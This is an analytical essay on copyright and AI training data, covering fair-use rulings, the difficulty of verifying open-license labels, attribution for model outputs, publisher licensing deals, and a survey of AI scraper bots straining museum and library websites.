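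US courts have not settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, though the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. In June 2025 two California trial judges had found that training generative models was fair use, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, but one of them thought it usually would not be (Contreras, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the news publishers suing OpenAI in New York were still waiting for a ruling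 in early November 2026.

### Clearing the rights in one image

Some developers do not want to depend on fair use, so they are building datasets from works that are free to use. In 2024 Weinberg looked at Source.Plus, a tool that offers more than 37 million images as public domain or CC0. Owners use CC0, a Creative Commons document, to give up their rights. He clicked on the first photograph he saw on the home page, a picture of a library reading room, and tried to confirm its CC0 label.

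Source.Plus had taken the picture from Wikimedia Commons, the media collection behind Wikipedia. Weinberg found there that a user named Philipslearning, whose account no longer seemed to exist, had copied it from the stock photo site Pixabay in March 2023. Pixabay's page listed the picture under a different license, which forbids selling the image on its own and would have made the CC0 label wrong. But Wikipedia's article on Pixabay suggested that anything uploaded before January 9, 2019 was CC0, and Pixabay's terms confirmed it. The picture had been uploaded in May 2016, so the label was very likely right.

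The example therefore gives no error rate, but it shows how much work it takes to confirm one label. At ten minutes per image, one person working full time would need about 3,000 years to check the whole collection.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) give a figure for how often license labels mislead. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched for Creative Commons markers and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. An automatic search would have accepted all 1,000, but only 537 applied the license to all of their text. On other sites, the marker might belong to a single photograph in an otherwise unlicensed article.

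The whole collection contains 693 million documents, or 234 million after filtering. If just one in a thousand of the filtered documents had the wrong license, there would be 234,000 mistakes. Weinberg asks how many should spoil a dataset, and whether it would matter if Disney owned ten of them. (His post refers to both 2 trillion and 2 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on about 1 trillion tokens, including repeats, and another on roughly the same mixture twice.)

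Kandpal and colleagues kept the work manageable by checking sources instead of individual documents. For example, they picked about 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and took 1.1 million videos from them. They also left out several large collections because they could not be confident that the licenses came from the copyright holders. This takes far less work than Weinberg's search, but wrongly accepting a source lets in everything it contains. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), however, concludes that comprehensive copyright management is impossible at this scale.

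The resulting models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of similar size, which had trained on unlicensed text. The new models did much worse than Qwen3 8B, which had trained on 36 trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. If courts rejected fair use, developers could still train useful models on open text, but they would have much less of it.

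### What would attribution mean for a model?

Even a perfectly labeled dataset would have license conditions. About half of the text in the main training mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used came from research papers, Stack Exchange posts and Wikimedia pages, and nearly all of that text has a license that requires credit.

In July 2024 Weinberg considered what giving that credit would involve. The simplest method would be to publish a file listing every source. He estimated that for a model trained on two well-known collections of web pages and captioned images, the list would have about 3 billion entries. It would name everyone, but he doubted that many creators would consider it meaningful credit. It also would not show which works mattered for a given answer. If a model writes a poem, the poems in its training data seem more important than the calculus problems, but it is not clear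 how to rank the works or how many to credit.

The chain of credit could also be very long. Developers use some models to prepare data for others and then adjust finished models with more data. OpenAI has said that lessons from training GPT-3.5 helped it train GPT-4. Weinberg asks whether people whose work went only into GPT-3.5 should get credit for GPT-4.

His skepticism comes partly from open source software, where programs often contain many others that each require attribution. He cites the lawyer Kate Downing, who found one product with a 15,385-page attribution document. While writing the post, he updated his printer and saw a credit to "Ty Coon, President of Vice". A reader pointed out that this is a made-up name from the sample notice in an old version of the GPL.

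These problems are real but not equally serious. A list of 3 billion entries is too long to read, but searching it could be useful, for instance to a photographer who wants to know whether a model trained on her pictures. Creative Commons licenses also allow flexibility in how credit is given. Kandpal and colleagues say that crediting sources is fairly easy when someone redistributes the dataset itself. They agree with Weinberg about outputs, describing tracing a model's predictions to particular training data as an active area of research.

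An open license may also require less than Weinberg's two alternatives suggest. The current Creative Commons attribution license, CC BY 4.0, requires credit from people who share a work or an adaptation of it. A company that copies an article for training and releases only the model would have to give credit if the model counts as a copy or adaptation of the article, which is unsettled. If it does not, the company could comply with the license without crediting anyone, but this would disappoint the open communities that, as Weinberg says, see attribution as part of their social contract.

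Crediting sources is much easier when an AI system looks something up. Weinberg's 2025 report on bots mentions that Claude can search the web and cite the pages it used, and some museums and libraries had noticed visitors arriving from AI systems. But these citations credit only the pages the system consulted for that answer, not the works it was trained on.

### GitHub Copilot

Weinberg's October 2022 post was about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. GitHub trained it on the public code it hosts, much of it under open licenses. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, objected that Copilot separates the code from its license and its authors. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, he called Copilot "a black hole of IP rights". He also worried that programmers would stop interacting with the communities that write open source software.

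Weinberg thought fair use plausibly covered Copilot's training, and noted that GitHub's terms of service might permit it anyway. He called himself a very bad coder and compared using Copilot to looking up an answer on the forum Stack Overflow, where code rarely comes with a proper license either. He acknowledged that a later version might draw people away from open source communities, or let them rebuild open source code outside its license. He thought such a version was hard to anticipate, but less than four years later Claude Code was used to rewrite chardet, an open source library.

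Weinberg ends the post with a broader concern, which he still holds, that using copyright against AI datasets could stretch the law in strange directions without solving the problem people care about. For instance, a programmer who feels exploited by Copilot can remove her code from GitHub whether or not the training was legal.

### Deals with publishers

By August 2024 several large publishers had agreed to license their material to AI companies. Weinberg argued that these deals were bad for nearly everyone else. A big publisher contributes only a small part of what a model needs, but it can demand more than its share because it can sue and attract public attention. He expected the result to look like Spotify, where major record labels and a few stars earn a lot and most musicians earn almost nothing.

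He also thought the deals could weaken fair use. One of the four factors courts consider is the effect on the potential market for the work. If publishers routinely sell training rights, a court is more likely to find that unlicensed training harms a real market. And if developers had to license everything, only the richest companies could afford to train new models.

Rightsholders see the deals as evidence that licensing works. *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, a symposium at Columbia Law School, included Matthew Stratton's paper *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees.* In another paper, Anita Huss-Ekerhult and Antonios Baris argued for collective licensing, in which one organization sells rights on behalf of many owners. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an economic argument that AI developers hurt themselves if they destroy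 the businesses that produce good human writing, because AI systems need a steady supply of it.

Weinberg wrote that arranging licenses for everything would be "somewhere between complicated and impossible". Collective licensing is a partial answer. It could help book authors and news publishers, who already have organizations to represent them, but it is harder to see how it would cover someone who wrote an old forum post. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, agrees with Weinberg that only large, concentrated rightsholders can make licensing deals.

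There is some evidence that smaller publishers are being left out. Executives at publishers smaller than People Inc., a large magazine company, told Digiday they were struggling to get AI companies' attention (Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*). But Weinberg's complaint on their behalf is slightly odd, because he says in a footnote that compensating everyone whose data trained a model is a bad idea. For him, the stronger objection must be the effect on fair use and competition.

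So far, the deals seem to have mattered less to the courts than Weinberg feared. In the Ross case, the trial judge counted harm to a potential market for legal AI training data, as Cleary Gottlieb explains, so he did not need to find that a market already existed. The two California judges held instead that authors were not entitled to a market for licensing their works as training data. The judges disagreed mainly over whether the law should count this market at all, which a contract signed by a publisher does not settle.

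The deals may also be payments for convenient access to data rather than for permission to use copyrighted work. Weinberg noted that AI companies' lawyers seemed to describe them that way. ProMarket, which published Sag's article, gives the example of Reddit, which has sold access to its users' posts but does not own the copyright in them and so could not sue for infringement.

Fagan (2026) proposes a compromise that would add no protection where owners are unlikely to withdraw their work. Where withdrawal is likely and negotiations fail, a standard, non-exclusive license would keep the material available. This would avoid Weinberg's worst outcome, in which every developer must negotiate with every owner. However, someone would still have to decide which works are valuable enough to qualify.

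### A survey of AI bots

Even if training is legal and requires no license fee, someone has to pay for the servers that developers copy from. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab sent a short survey to mailing lists for people who run online collections at museums, libraries and similar institutions. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports on 43 responses and 17 follow-up interviews, eight of them by email.

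Traffic had risen at 39 of the 43 institutions. According to the report's summary, 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. But the survey question was only whether they attributed the increase to "bot traffic". Respondents knew the study was about AI, so they may well have had AI bots in mind, but Weinberg admits that identifying the source of traffic is "more art than science". He also warns that institutions with bot problems were more likely to reply. The survey is therefore good evidence that the problem is widespread, but not of what share of institutions have it.

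The bots tend to arrive in large numbers for a short time. One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but about once a month the number jumped to around 10,000. Unlike people, bots open every link and download every version of an image. The University of North Carolina's library had about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, and then 11,329 on a single day in December. Many institutions noticed the bots only when their sites went down, because common analytics tools leave bots out of their counts. Some then found they had fewer human visitors than they thought, including one that revised a monthly total from 1 million to 125,000.

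Thirty-two institutions were trying to keep bots out. Many blocked groups of internet addresses, and some blocked all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. Others used commercial services such as Cloudflare, which often helped but sometimes blocked real people. One collection could not readmit a school that Cloudflare had mistaken for a bot. Requiring visitors to log in would keep out more bots, but most institutions were reluctant to require this because they wanted their collections to be easy to use.

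All of this takes money and staff time. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10%. Seven respondents were taking no measures, though, and some that had detected bots said the bots caused no real trouble.

Weinberg found no evidence that bots treated openly licensed collections differently from closed ones. He concluded that museums have no reason to avoid open licenses to keep their collections out of training data. This fits his two alternatives, since a developer who relies on fair use has no reason to check the license. But the survey did not compare traffic at similar open and closed collections, so it could have missed a modest difference.

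### Can a new robots.txt help?

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to leave alone. The file cannot block bots, so it works only when the people running them choose to follow it. Almost all respondents at least mentioned updating theirs, and none reported that it made a large difference. Weinberg still concludes that efforts to revise robots.txt may be the best way forward.

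His reason is that developers and institutions both need the collections to stay online. Robots.txt worked for decades because search engines saw that respecting it was in their long-term interest. AI developers could get the same data by sending fewer bots over a longer period, and institutions could give better access to developers that cooperate. In a post accompanying the report, Weinberg suggested that developers might eventually adopt a standard delay between requests.

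This optimism is hard to reconcile with some of his findings. Respondents described bots that came from hundreds of thousands or even millions of internet addresses and often did not identify themselves honestly. If a museum cannot tell who sent a bot, it cannot reward that developer for behaving well. A developer that slows its bots down also bears the whole disadvantage, while its competitors share the benefit of a museum that stays online. Search engines had more to lose by behaving badly, because websites wanted their visits and could identify them.

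The proposals Weinberg cites would not necessarily solve the problem either. Most would let a site state whether developers may use its contents for AI training, but the museums' immediate problem is how quickly bots make requests. A museum that welcomes AI training would have no reason to refuse permission, and the bots' requests could still crash its server.

Since the report came out, large publishers have also been working on standards for AI licensing. According to Digiday, People Inc. is helping to develop one with IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry standards group. Such standards could help publishers charge for their material, but they are less suited to a museum that wants to give its collection away and only needs the bots to slow down.
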